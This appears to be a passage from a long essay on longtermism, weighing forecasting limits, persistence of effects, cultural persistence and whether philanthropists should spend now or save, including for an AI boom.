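The result is very sensitive to p when p is close to 50%. If the chance of helping in the turbulent period is 57% instead of 55%, the action is worth 0.56, and the turbulent period is again more influential. Hardly anyone can estimate the chance that a policy will help over the next century to within two percentage points.

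Complex cluelessness may mean that there is no single p to put into the formula. Suppose the evidence supports any figure from 45% to 65%. With stakes of 4, the action could be worth anything from −0.4 to 1.2. Raising the stakes to 400 multiplies both ends of the range by 100 but doesn't help anyone decide whether to act. A donor can still act if she settles on the middle of the range, but she should admit that much of her answer comes from that choice.

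The formula applies only to actions that might do as much harm as good. Vaccinating people against a deadly disease or tracking an asteroid might do nothing but is much less likely to backfire, so an altruist who is unsure about the future has reason to favour such work. Its effects on population and politics over a thousand years could still be good or bad, but at least one of its large effects is clearly good.

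### How far ahead experts can see

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined how quickly foresight fades by scoring forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next five, ten and 25 years. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to test nuclear weapons and openly declare that they had them. The second group also estimated how likely various borders were to change, through secession or otherwise. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance.

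They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. They compared the forecasters with a simple rule that gives every country the average rate of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
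|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: average-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: average-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists did well even over 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to cases in which a country became a declared nuclear power and 9% to those in which it didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that, given one country that changed its status within 25 years and one that didn't, the specialists' forecasts had a 97% chance of ranking the two correctly, compared with 89% for the others.

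Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts about it. Specialists on borders did no better than the other forecasters on that subject. With each extra year, errors grew two and a half times as fast in forecasts about borders as in forecasts about nuclear weapons.

These results count against the strongest form of the stability objection. The world economy roughly doubled between 1997 and 2022, yet some people could foresee important political facts 25 years ahead. Fast growth doesn't make everything unpredictable, because some things still change slowly.

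But the sample was small, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) openly joined the nuclear powers, which is too few to generalise far from. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only among multiples of 10%, so nearly two-thirds of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever foresight they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

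The calm matters most when judging forecasts of rare disasters, which are what longtermists worry about. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. No attack came, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. The two groups gave almost the same answer for the next hundred years, about 40%, and nobody can score those forecasts until 2097.

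There is hardly any evidence about how accurate forecasts are over longer periods. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney says he knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead. Even forecasts of ten years or more are hard to score, partly because people often stated them too vaguely to judge whether they came true (Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*). Tarsney also quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that no one weighing up effects rationally would rely on a forecast beyond "a few centuries at most".

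### Events that cancel an effect

A correct prediction is of little use to a longtermist if later events soon undo what she achieves. Tarsney looks at attempts to move the world into a better state that lasts. Such an attempt makes a lasting difference only if the better state lasts and, without the attempt, the world would have stayed in a worse one.

The second condition, that the change would not have happened anyway, is easy to overlook. Campaigners in New Zealand won women the vote in 1893, and women there still have it. But most other democracies followed within a few decades, and New Zealand would probably have done so too if the campaign had failed. Even if the right lasts a thousand years, the campaigners may have brought it forward by only twenty or thirty. Rapid change can shorten the difference reformers make, either by overturning their reform or by bringing it about without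 them. Someone else is especially likely to bring about the same change when it is an invention, because several teams are often close to the same discovery.

Tarsney calls later events that cancel a difference exogenous nullifying events. Suppose someone's spending raises the chance that civilization survives some danger. A later catastrophe might destroy civilization anyway, or, if it did collapse, something equally good might replace it. If such events come at a constant rate r, the expected good done is:

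p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, v(t) is the value of civilization in year t, and e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the difference by year t. If v is the same every year, the expression equals p × v/r, which is the earlier product of stakes, persistence and change in probability.

To see what r would have to be, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which could add about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to fund work on preventing an existential catastrophe. He deliberately chooses figures unfavourable to the second option. The money would pay for 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work people will do in the next thousand years, and he assumes that this raises the chance of survival by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

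Even with this tiny p, the money does more good in preventing catastrophe if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years on average. That result assumes people eventually settle space at a tenth of the speed of light. The region they occupy then grows with the cube of time, so most of the value comes late.

If people stay on Earth, the conditions are much stricter. Suppose ten billion people live there in good health for as long as civilization lasts. Preventing catastrophe is then worth 0.0002 healthy years for each year that the difference lasts, so the difference must last 50 million years for prevention to match the health programmes. But the answer depends at least as much on p, for which Tarsney lists a very wide range of estimates.

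| Increase in the chance of survival per $1 million | Time the difference must last on Earth to match the health programmes |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ (Tarsney's cautious figure) | 50 million years |
| 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ (high estimate for work on engineered diseases) | 1,250 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (estimate for reducing extinction risk in general) | 10 years |

The last figure comes from a guess that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Tarsney warns against taking any of these numbers too seriously. But if the last one is even roughly right, the work would be worth doing for the sake of people already alive, almost no matter how turbulent the future is.

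Tarsney's model keeps r, the rate of cancelling events, constant, while the growth argument concerns a period when r may be unusually high. Suppose r is 1% a year while growth is fast and one in a million a year afterwards. If fast growth lasts another 200 years, a difference made today has a 14% chance of surviving that period and lasts about 135,000 years on average. With the lower rate throughout, it would last a million years on average, so the period of higher risk makes the action about seven times less valuable. If fast growth lasts another 1,000 years, the difference lasts only about 145 years on average, and the action is almost 7,000 times less valuable. A short fast-growth period therefore strengthens the case for acting now, both because a difference made today is more likely to survive it and because this century has a larger share of whatever the period will decide.

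Nobody knows the true rate, and this uncertainty changes the calculation again. If you are 99% sure that a difference will last 100 years on average, but think there is a 1% chance it will last a million, its expected duration is about 10,100 years, almost all of which comes from the 1% chance. Tarsney finds that this kind of uncertainty makes the case for longtermism considerably stronger, but only for people willing to act on small probabilities of enormous benefits. People who distrust such bets have good reason to care whether the present is turbulent, but those who accept them have less, because only overwhelming evidence of turbulence could rule out the small chance that a difference will last a very long time.

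### Washing out over a billion years

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the effects of an action fade into complete obscurity. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, he claims that nobody can justifiably believe that anything they do now will have more than a negligible good influence a billion years from now.

One version of Schwitzgebel's argument concerns infinity. If there is any chance that an action will have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, its expected value is undefined. A donor then can't use expected value to show that giving to charity is better than burning down a neighbour's house. This problem affects any theory that adds up consequences without limit, and longtermists can avoid it by counting effects only up to some distant date. Schwitzgebel replies that if ignorance justifies a distant cutoff, it may also justify a much earlier one.

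Another version, from Schwitzgebel, is closer to Greaves's view. He thinks it is easy to make up a story about the distant future and attach numbers to it, and gives a deliberately shocking example. Suppose a nuclear war now had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for the next 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those 10,000 years would be 13.3% without the war and 14.0% with it.

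His point is that longtermists' own stories may be no better supported than this one, not that anyone should start a war. The calculation is fragile. If the war had a 10% chance of causing extinction instead of 5%, humanity's chance of surviving would be 13.2%, slightly lower than with peace. The premise that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people is also much more plausible than the premise that a fright would make every generation for 10,000 years more careful. After the First World War, the fear of another one didn't last even a generation.

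Schwitzgebel also argues that even if a guess in favour of some action were justified, the action's expected effect after a billion years would be too small to matter. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and disputes an objection from his earlier essay that has a similar result. If each century carries a 1% risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving a million years is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. But even a small chance that people will make themselves safe would again account for nearly all of the expected future.

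The washout argument does not support MacAskill's claim that stable times are better for longtermists. If effects a billion years away are hopelessly obscure, they are just as obscure to someone in a quiet farming village as to someone living through an industrial revolution. In *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future*, published in The Latecomer, Schwitzgebel also allows guesses about the next hundred years, and perhaps the next thousand. Someone who accepted a thousand-year limit could still ask whether this century is a better time to act than the next nine, though the stakes would be much smaller.

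### Whether instability weakens tradition

Economists have tried to measure how long cultures keep the customs of earlier generations, and whether instability makes them keep fewer. Following ancestral customs makes sense when conditions have stayed much the same, because those customs have been tested over time. They are a poorer guide when conditions keep changing.

Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this idea in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). They used temperature reconstructions for the years 500 to 1900 to measure how much the climate varied from one generation to the next where people's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors had lived with more variation said tradition mattered less to them. In the United States, descendants of immigrants from places with more variation were less likely to marry within their group or to speak its language at home.

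This finding supports the view that instability weakens persistence. The American comparison is particularly useful because it includes people who now live in the same country but whose ancestors lived in different climates. But a change in climate is very different from a change in technology. The finding also complicates the stability objection, because if a lack of respect for tradition has passed down through many generations, then at least one cultural trait survived centuries of instability.

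In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth describe something similar in German towns. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. They report that towns where this happened had more violence against Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party and more deportations after 1933. The pattern lasted for nearly 600 years, although many of the towns had no Jewish residents for centuries in between. It was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, where newcomers and outside contacts gave people other views to adopt.

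Fast growth usually brings trade and migration, so this is evidence that growth weakens the influence of the past. It is also evidence that an attitude can last for centuries without anyone planning it. Neither study shows that a person could have created such an attitude on purpose. A longtermist in 1350 who wanted to leave the opposite legacy would not have known which towns to work in or what to do there.

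Statistical problems make all of this less certain. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in many ways, so two unrelated maps can look similar by chance. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies of this kind and replaced the historical variable in each with random noise that was just as similar between neighbouring places. In most cases, the noise explained modern differences at least as well as the real history.

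Suppose a study covers 300 towns in ten regions, and towns in the same region are nearly identical. The study then has closer to ten independent observations than 300. A test that treats all the towns as independent will understate its margin of error by a factor of about five and a half, which is enough to make a coincidence look like a decisive result.

Kelly's criticism means that a strong correlation on a map is weak evidence of persistence until someone has checked it against noise of this kind, though it doesn't prove that persistence is rare. The same caution applies to claims that trade or an unstable climate weakens persistence, because they depend on comparing places in the same way. History gives some support to MacAskill's view that the effects of people's actions don't last as long when change is rapid, but not enough to estimate r.

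### Outcomes that nobody chooses

In the 1630s, Japan's rulers cut off most contact with the outside world. They foresaw the effects of this policy fairly well, and it survived every challenge at home for more than two centuries. But industrial growth elsewhere made the policy impossible to maintain, and it ended after the United States sent steam-powered warships to demand access in 1853.

Competition of this kind could leave people unable to steer the future at all. Hanson thinks it would eventually fill the world with beings who do little but work. In a 2009 essay, he called the present a "dream time". When most people lived close to subsistence, groups whose beliefs or customs made it harder to survive lost ground to other groups. In the last few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, so people can now keep beliefs and habits that would once have ruined them.

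Hanson repeats the idea in The Generalist's interview *Modern Meditations* (2025), where he calls the era "especially delusional and undisciplined by selective pressures or constraints". He says that in the 1700s, poverty, war and famine constantly tested hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. Today, he says, there is something close to a single world culture, which is rich enough to escape those tests and drifts with little to correct it. He considers falling birth rates an obvious example of harmful drift.

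If he is right, fast growth gives people more freedom than ever, but much of what they do with it won't last. Suppose two groups start the same size, and one holds values that reduce its growth by 1% a year. After 500 years, the other group is about 145 times as large. If the values reduce growth by only 0.1% a year, the other group is 1.6 times as large, and both still matter. Someone who wants her values to survive competition therefore has to consider how much they slow the growth of the group that holds them, as well as how many people she can persuade.

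Hanson's history overstates the contrast. Peasant cultures also kept expensive customs, and he points out in the same interview that some ancient societies spent as much as a quarter of their output on monuments. He suggests that these projects united people, which may have helped such societies compete. If even building pyramids could help a society compete, it is hard to tell in advance which modern values competition will remove.

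In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how competition could cause people to lose control over decisions without anyone intending it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems come to fill these roles better and more cheaply, companies and governments that refuse to use them will fall behind. People would then lose bargaining power gradually, with no single decision to oppose. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if no AI system tried to seize power, and that the loss could become permanent.

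Oil states are a partial comparison. A government funded by oil revenue doesn't need its citizens' taxes, and many such governments give their citizens little say. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. The pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is real, but institutions that exist before it begins can resist it.

This suggests that competition changes which kinds of work have the most influence. A company that refuses to use a profitable but harmful technology will probably lose its customers to another, so paying it to refuse achieves little, but changing the rules for all companies at once can achieve a great deal, as the agreement on CFCs did. Such agreements are hard to reach when the participants are rivals and can gain a lot by cheating, and they are hardest to reach when technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.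 Rapid change therefore makes the most valuable kind of action more difficult, though not necessarily impossible.

Collingridge's dilemma is also at its worst early in such a process. People have the most power to set limits before they start to lose that power, when most of them still see the danger as speculative.

### Acting close to the decision

The stability objection is strongest against projects like the Swedish oaks, whose benefits arrive only after a long series of unpredictable events. It is much weaker against someone who acts just before a lasting decision. If a treaty or constitution is about to settle something permanently, she needs to know whether her money can change the result in the next five years, not what the world will look like in 500. That is much closer to what the forecasters in Tetlock's study could do.

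She still can't avoid long-range judgement completely. She has to recognise that the decision will last, and many people have wrongly believed this about decisions in their own time. She also has to know which result is better, and cluelessness about values is no easier to overcome when the decision is near. But predicting that something will persist requires an argument about what could overturn it, and she can often make that argument without predicting everything else that will happen.

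Fast change may even make a distant outcome easier to foresee, because the outcome arrives sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's distinction between risk per year and risk per invention applies to plans as well as to catastrophes. Suppose the shape of the future depends on the next ten major inventions, and each has a 5% chance of upsetting a plan. The plan has a 60% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take 50 years or 1,000. But if wars, elections and other events unrelated to technology also have a 0.5% chance of upsetting the plan each year, its chance of surviving falls to 47% over 50 years and 0.4% over 1,000.

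MacAskill's objection is therefore weak against a plan that only has to last until technology stops changing, unless inventions become more disruptive when they arrive close together. It is stronger against a plan with a fixed date, such as growing timber for the year 2200, because faster change means more inventions will arrive before then.

The upheavals that would ruin a donor's long-term project could also ruin a fund meant to last for centuries. Turbulence is therefore a reason to save rather than act now only if it would do more damage to what she could do today than to what she would pass on.

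## Whether to spend now or save for later

Even if people's choices are now settling lasting outcomes, and a donor can tell which outcomes are better, she might do more good by leaving her money for someone else to spend later. MacAskill thinks waiting is the better default. If civilization may last a billion years, a delay of two centuries gives up almost none of the future she could affect, and her fund can grow enormously in the meantime. Spending now would be better only if some of today's opportunities will be far worse, or gone, by the time the fund has grown.

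### A model of patient giving

MacAskill takes his framework from Trammell, and he identifies influence with the factor Trammell uses to scale the opportunities at each time. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, starts from a donor with a fixed fund who earns a constant return r on whatever she hasn't spent. The more she spends at any one time, the less good a further unit does, and γ measures how steeply this value falls. Doubling her spending halves the value of one more unit if γ is 1, the logarithmic case used earlier, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2. A discount rate δ gives less weight to good done later.

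Even a donor who cares equally about people at all times needs a δ above zero, because each year there is some chance that her fund will fail, that its managers will abandon its purpose, or that there will be nobody left to help. MacAskill includes the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in in δ.

Under the best plan, the last unit she spends does the same expected good at every time, after allowing for growth and loss. Otherwise she could do better by moving money from one time to another. In Trammell's model, this means spending a constant share of the fund each year:

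share spent each year = (δ + (γ − 1) × r) / γ

When γ is 1, the share is δ, so a donor who faces a 1% yearly chance of loss should spend 1% of her fund each year, whether it earns 5% or 20%. A higher return gives her more to spend later, but because she will be richer then, each extra dollar will do less good, and the two effects cancel exactly. When γ is 2, she should spend 3% a year if the fund earns 5%, and 10.5% if it earns 20%. When γ is 0.5 and the fund earns 5%, the formula gives a negative number. No best plan exists in that case, because she could always do more good by waiting longer. High returns are therefore a reason to save only if she can spend a lot at once without running out of good projects.

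A change in opportunities has the same effect as a change in δ. If opportunities get worse by 4% a year, the donor with a γ of 1 should spend 5% of her fund each year instead of 1%. If they improve for a while and then level off, she should spend less than 1% a year until the improvement ends. She should never stop spending, because the less she spends at any time, the more good an extra unit of spending would do.

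Most causes have several funders, some more patient than others. Trammell cites a survey of donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Of the 377 people who answered a question about timing, 44% did not discount good merely because it was done later, while 10% discounted it by at least 5% a year. When a patient funder and an impatient one support the same thing, in the model the impatient one pays for all of it at first and the patient one pays for all of it afterwards. If nearly all the money is in impatient hands, a small patient donor does best by saving everything until that money runs down. Trammell finds that a law forcing such a donor to pay out a minimum each year could be almost as bad, by the donor's own values, as confiscating the fund.

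### Compounding against loss

MacAskill calculates that a fund earning a real return of 5% grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. The world economy grows too, but he argues that investments usually grow faster. If the return is one percentage point above the growth rate, the fund's share of the world economy grows about sevenfold over the same 200 years.

The first figure matters for a project with a fixed cost, such as deflecting an asteroid, if nobody else pays for it first. The second matters in a contest over values or policy.

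Both figures are for a fund that survives and keeps its purpose. A government may seize the fund, its trustees may adopt different goals, or a catastrophe may destroy it. If the combined chance of these events is 1% a year, the fund has a 13% chance of lasting 200 years. A sevenfold rise in its share, multiplied by 0.13, leaves the expected share at about 0.9 times what it was at the start.

| Yearly chance of losing the fund | Chance that it lasts 200 years | Expected size at a 5% return (start = 1) | Expected share of the world economy, with a return one point above growth (start = 1) |
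|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17,000 | 7.3 |
| 0.5% | 37% | 6,300 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 13% | 2,300 | 0.98 |
| 2% | 1.8% | 300 | 0.13 |

A comment on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* points out that expropriation and changes in values lower a fund's expected return in ways that historical market returns leave out, even if the donor spreads her money over several funds. For example, a stock index can do well for a century while a charity invested in it abandons its original purpose.

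However, some losses don't count against saving. If civilization ends in year 100, money that a longtermist spent in year 0 to improve the distant future is also wasted, unless it could have prevented the disaster. If half of the 1% comes from catastrophes of this kind, only the other half puts saving at a disadvantage, and the saved fund is worth about 2.7 times as much in a contest as money spent today.

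Uncertainty about the loss rate also favours saving. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year, the fund has a 42% chance of lasting 200 years, compared with 12% if the rate were known to be their average, 1.05%. It is unclear from history which rate is right. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, a forum exchange prompted by Trammell's work, debates what the failure of old charities, including the Islamic endowments called waqfs, implies about a new one's prospects. Even if most of them failed, a careful founder today might have a fair chance of creating one that lasts, especially if many earlier founders never tried to.

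*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) raises a different objection to saving on behalf of others. If a donor gives cash to poor people, they can put it in the same index fund a foundation would use. If they choose to spend it instead, the donor has some reason to think the money is worth more to them now. This is a good argument against a fund that would help the same families later, but people who haven't been born yet can't invest a gift or say when they would like it.

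### What fast growth does to a fund

Fast growth often brings high returns, but a fund grows relative to the economy only if its return exceeds the economy's growth rate. MacAskill cites the economist Thomas Piketty for the claim that returns do exceed growth. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty estimated that the return on wealth was well above world growth for most of history. However, he found that after taxes and losses it fell below growth for much of the twentieth century, when the economy grew faster than ever before and wars and inflation wiped out many fortunes. The sevenfold gain depends on the gap between returns and growth, which may therefore be smallest in periods of fast growth like the present one.

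Growth can also make a fund's purpose obsolete. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent at 5% to young tradesmen who had served an apprenticeship. He calculated that each fund would grow to £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000, and the rest would grow to about £4 million in another hundred years, or $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. Factories soon replaced apprenticeships, and the funds ran short of suitable borrowers. Both funds survived for 200 years, but in 1990 Boston's held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, far less than Franklin had planned.

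A fund with a broad purpose is less likely to become obsolete, but its trustees have more room to spend the money in ways the donor would have disliked.

### Has influence been rising?

Better decisions later could justify waiting even if the fund doesn't grow. MacAskill argues that people's influence has risen through history, mainly because they have learned more and found better opportunities. Since knowledge and opportunities should keep improving, he expects the people who inherit a fund to have more influence than the person who leaves it.

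MacAskill asks what a well-educated European should have done with her money in 1600, and he thinks we should clearly prefer that she had passed it on to us. She would have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, and she had no idea how long the future might be. He gives even more weight to her moral beliefs, since most Europeans then accepted slavery and torture and thought that women and people of other religions mattered less.

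MacAskill finds the comparison with 1920 or 1970 less clear-cut but thinks it supports the same conclusion. Scientists developed the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, which studies how to compare futures with different numbers of people, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. Even a donor who only wanted to help her contemporaries had worse options in the 1920s, when nobody could make cheap lifesaving medicines for the world's poorest people. Important gaps remain. He mentions that we know little about whether civilization would recover from a collapse and have no good theory of how to value tiny chances of enormous benefits.

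Mogensen replies that all of these comparisons are with the present. They show that people now are more influential than people in 1600, 1920 or 1970, but MacAskill says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than those in 1200. The evidence for a steady trend is therefore weaker than it seems. Mogensen adds that, by MacAskill's own random-sampling rule, we should also start out doubting that we are more influential than everyone before us.

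A donor in 1900 certainly knew more science than one in 1600, but influence probably hasn't risen as smoothly. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and by 1970 five countries had tested the bomb. Someone trying to prevent a nuclear arms race in 1946 knew less than someone trying in 1970, but may have had a much better chance of success.

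Moral progress is a weaker basis for the induction than scientific progress. People judge past values by their own, so even values that drifted at random would seem to have improved as they got closer to today's. If values keep drifting, they will move away from those of today's donor. She would then think her fund had lost its purpose, even if her heirs saw the change as progress. She can count the change as a gain only if, like MacAskill, she expects later people to have better reasons for their views.

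The donor of 1600 also illustrates Mogensen's earlier point that investing may have become more valuable along with direct spending. Her heirs in 1650 would have shared nearly all her errors, so she could have gained from better judgement only by keeping the fund intact for centuries. At 5%, a single pound invested in 1600 would now be worth about a billion pounds. Many people left endowments then, but none has grown like that, partly because most spent their income every year and partly because the rest were lost to wars, frauds and changes of religion. Today's donor can invest more safely and may not have to wait as long for important discoveries, so spending and investing are both better options for her than they were for the donor of 1600.

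How long it is worth waiting to learn more depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong choice only wastes the money, raising the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 100% makes a fund 1.7 times as useful. A loss of 1% a year would cancel that gain in about 50 years. But if a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, raising the chance from 55% to 75% makes the fund five times as useful, and the same yearly loss would take about 160 years to cancel the gain. Waiting to learn is therefore most valuable for work that could backfire, such as trying to shape a society's values, and least valuable for work that is very unlikely to, such as vaccination.

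MacAskill thinks altruists should eventually stop waiting. He expects learning to slow down at some point and thinks it may already have begun to. Each generation that waits also has slightly less future left to improve. Once knowledge levels off, he would spend large sums at especially pivotal moments. This advice suits a world in which such moments keep coming. But if a few inventions determine the future while people are still learning quickly, donors who wait to learn more will be too late to influence it.

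### Saving for an AI boom

Since 2025 the debate has shifted from saving for centuries to saving for a few years. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the next five to ten years are "a special time", partly because AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once. He and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that large donors should hold most of their money until AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that markets don't seem to expect this.

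A reader of Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* doubts the forecast and suggests that anyone who can reliably earn such returns should start a trading firm. Even if the forecast is right, Trammell's formula shows that high returns aren't enough to justify saving. For a sole funder with a γ of 1, the share of today's fund to spend before 2030 depends only on how much of the total opportunity falls before then, not on how fast the fund grows.

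MacAskill and Davidson also argue that AI could give donors better opportunities later. Charities now struggle to hire good people quickly, so a donor who gives away billions in a year soon runs out of good projects. If AI systems could replace human staff, she could pay for as much skilled work as she liked. In the model, this would both improve the opportunities and lower γ, and either change favours waiting. MacAskill worries that the plan could still fail if organisations have to learn through a series of real-world trials, which extra thinking can't speed up.

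Manifund, which funds charitable projects, says that MacAskill's draft suggested a large donor might give away about 5% of her current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund suggests 30 to 50%. It argues that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow along with hers. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold to $10 billion, others will be giving a trillion dollars a year, and total spending will have grown by a factor of 500. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, each dollar she saved would do a fiftieth as much good as a dollar given now.

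The example assumes that new donors will fund the same things. A trillion dollars for hospitals and universities would hardly reduce the value of a grant for research on preventing a permanent tyranny. Newly rich donors may also give slowly and unevenly, as *We need unhobbled donors* predicts. It concludes that individual donors should give quickly to projects that the largest funders will neglect. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) likewise argues that a donation will go much further in the next few months than in a few years.

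A donor who invests in AI tends to have more money when each dollar does less good. Suppose an AI boom and a slump are equally likely, and the good a dollar does falls in proportion to other donors' spending on her cause. In the boom her fund grows tenfold, but their spending grows twentyfold. In the slump her fund halves and their spending stays the same. On average she ends up with 5.25 times as much money, yet in either case each dollar she saved does half as much good as it would have done today. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) allows returns, costs and the discount rate to move together, which matters a good deal when one technology drives all three.

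*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* uses a simpler model, in which a donor who knew the date of the transition would give an equal amount each year until then. Since nobody knows the date, the model spreads donations according to how likely each date is. It leaves out investment returns, so it can't settle the disagreement between MacAskill and Manifund.

### When to spend, save or build

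For a donor too small to affect total spending much, the comparison comes down to a product:

value of saving ÷ value of spending = growth of the fund × chance it survives × gain in judgement × change in opportunities

The last term covers how much others will be spending and whether the outcome will still be open. The figures below are illustrative and assume a 1% yearly chance of loss and, except in the last row, a 5% return. They also assume that a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good, and that the chance of choosing rightly rises from 55% now to 57% in ten years or 75% in 200.

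| Situation | Growth of the fund | Chance it survives | Gain in judgement | Change in opportunities | Saving ÷ spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years; others' spending grows 4% a year | 17,300 | 0.134 | 5 | 1/2,550 | 4.5 |
| The same, with a 90% chance that the outcome is settled first | 17,300 | 0.134 | 5 | 1/25,500 | 0.45 |
| 10 years; others' spending grows 4% a year | 1.63 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 1/1.48 | 1.4 |
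| 10 years; others' spending grows tenfold | 1.63 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 1/10 | 0.2 |
| 10 years; the fund and others' spending both grow tenfold | 10 | 0.90 | 1.4 | 1/10 | 1.3 |

An unusual era favours spending now if good opportunities are about to close or many other funders are about to arrive. In the 200-year example, spending now is better only if the chance that the outcome will be settled before the 200 years are up exceeds about 78%. The growth rate alone doesn't come close to justifying a probability that high. A saved fund also doesn't have to wait the full 200 years, because its trustees can spend the money sooner if they see a decision coming, say, five years ahead. The possibility of an early decision is therefore a reason to spend today only if the decision might come without warning, or if the useful work takes longer than the warning allows.

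Saving is better when the outcome can probably still be influenced later, the money will probably still be used for its intended purpose, and a mistaken choice now could do real harm. Fast growth can strengthen the case for saving if people are learning quickly, because even a short delay may then prevent a bad mistake. It weakens the case if the upheaval it brings also threatens the fund.

The change in opportunities matters most in these examples and is the hardest to estimate. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* states that there is no simple model or empirical finding for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. A donor who is unsure can spend part of her fund on research. Suppose she has $100 million to spend in ten years and a 55% chance of choosing well. If research raised this to 60%, every remaining dollar would do twice as much expected good, so she could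 spend up to half of the fund on the research without reducing the expected good she does. The research is worth more if other donors also use the results.

Building organisations and training people make sense when money will be plentiful but the ability to use it will be scarce. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, it would be 2.6 to 9.3 times as large after a decade, while a fund earning 5% a year would be only 1.6 times as large. Communities can fall apart or change their values, and past recruitment may have been unusually easy, but the difference is large enough that community building could fall well short of its past growth and still outperform the fund.

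MacAskill agrees that some early spending is worthwhile because it lets donors give more effectively later, and thinks this may often be the best use of money now. Manifund replies that most ordinary giving already does this, since it helps new organisations start and shows donors what works. A commenter on a forum copy of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives pilot factories and growing plants under nuclear-winter conditions as examples. Crops take a season to grow, so a donor who waits until the danger is obvious can't fund ten years of trials in a single year, however much she has saved.

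## What the growth argument adds to the case for urgency about AI

AI that can do research as well as people can is the most likely source of a decisive moment within the next few years. People who argue for preparing quickly use the growth anomaly in two ways. Some treat it as direct evidence that humanity is settling lasting outcomes now. Karnofsky mostly uses it to answer readers who find the prediction of such AI this century too extraordinary to believe.

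Making a claim easier to believe is different from showing that it is true. Suppose a friend writes in July that it is snowing outside her window. You may doubt her until you remember that she lives in the far south of Chile. Her address makes the report easier to believe, but if she had written nothing, you couldn't conclude from her address that it was snowing.

### The burden of proof

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but thinks the claim that transformative AI will arrive in the next few decades is less extraordinary than it seems. He calls AI transformative if it is powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He puts the chance that it arrives at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Multiplying the 2100 figure by the chances he gives to the consequences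 of such AI yields about one in three for his modest claim about this century and one in six for his ambitious one, which is roughly the 15–30% he sets out to defend.

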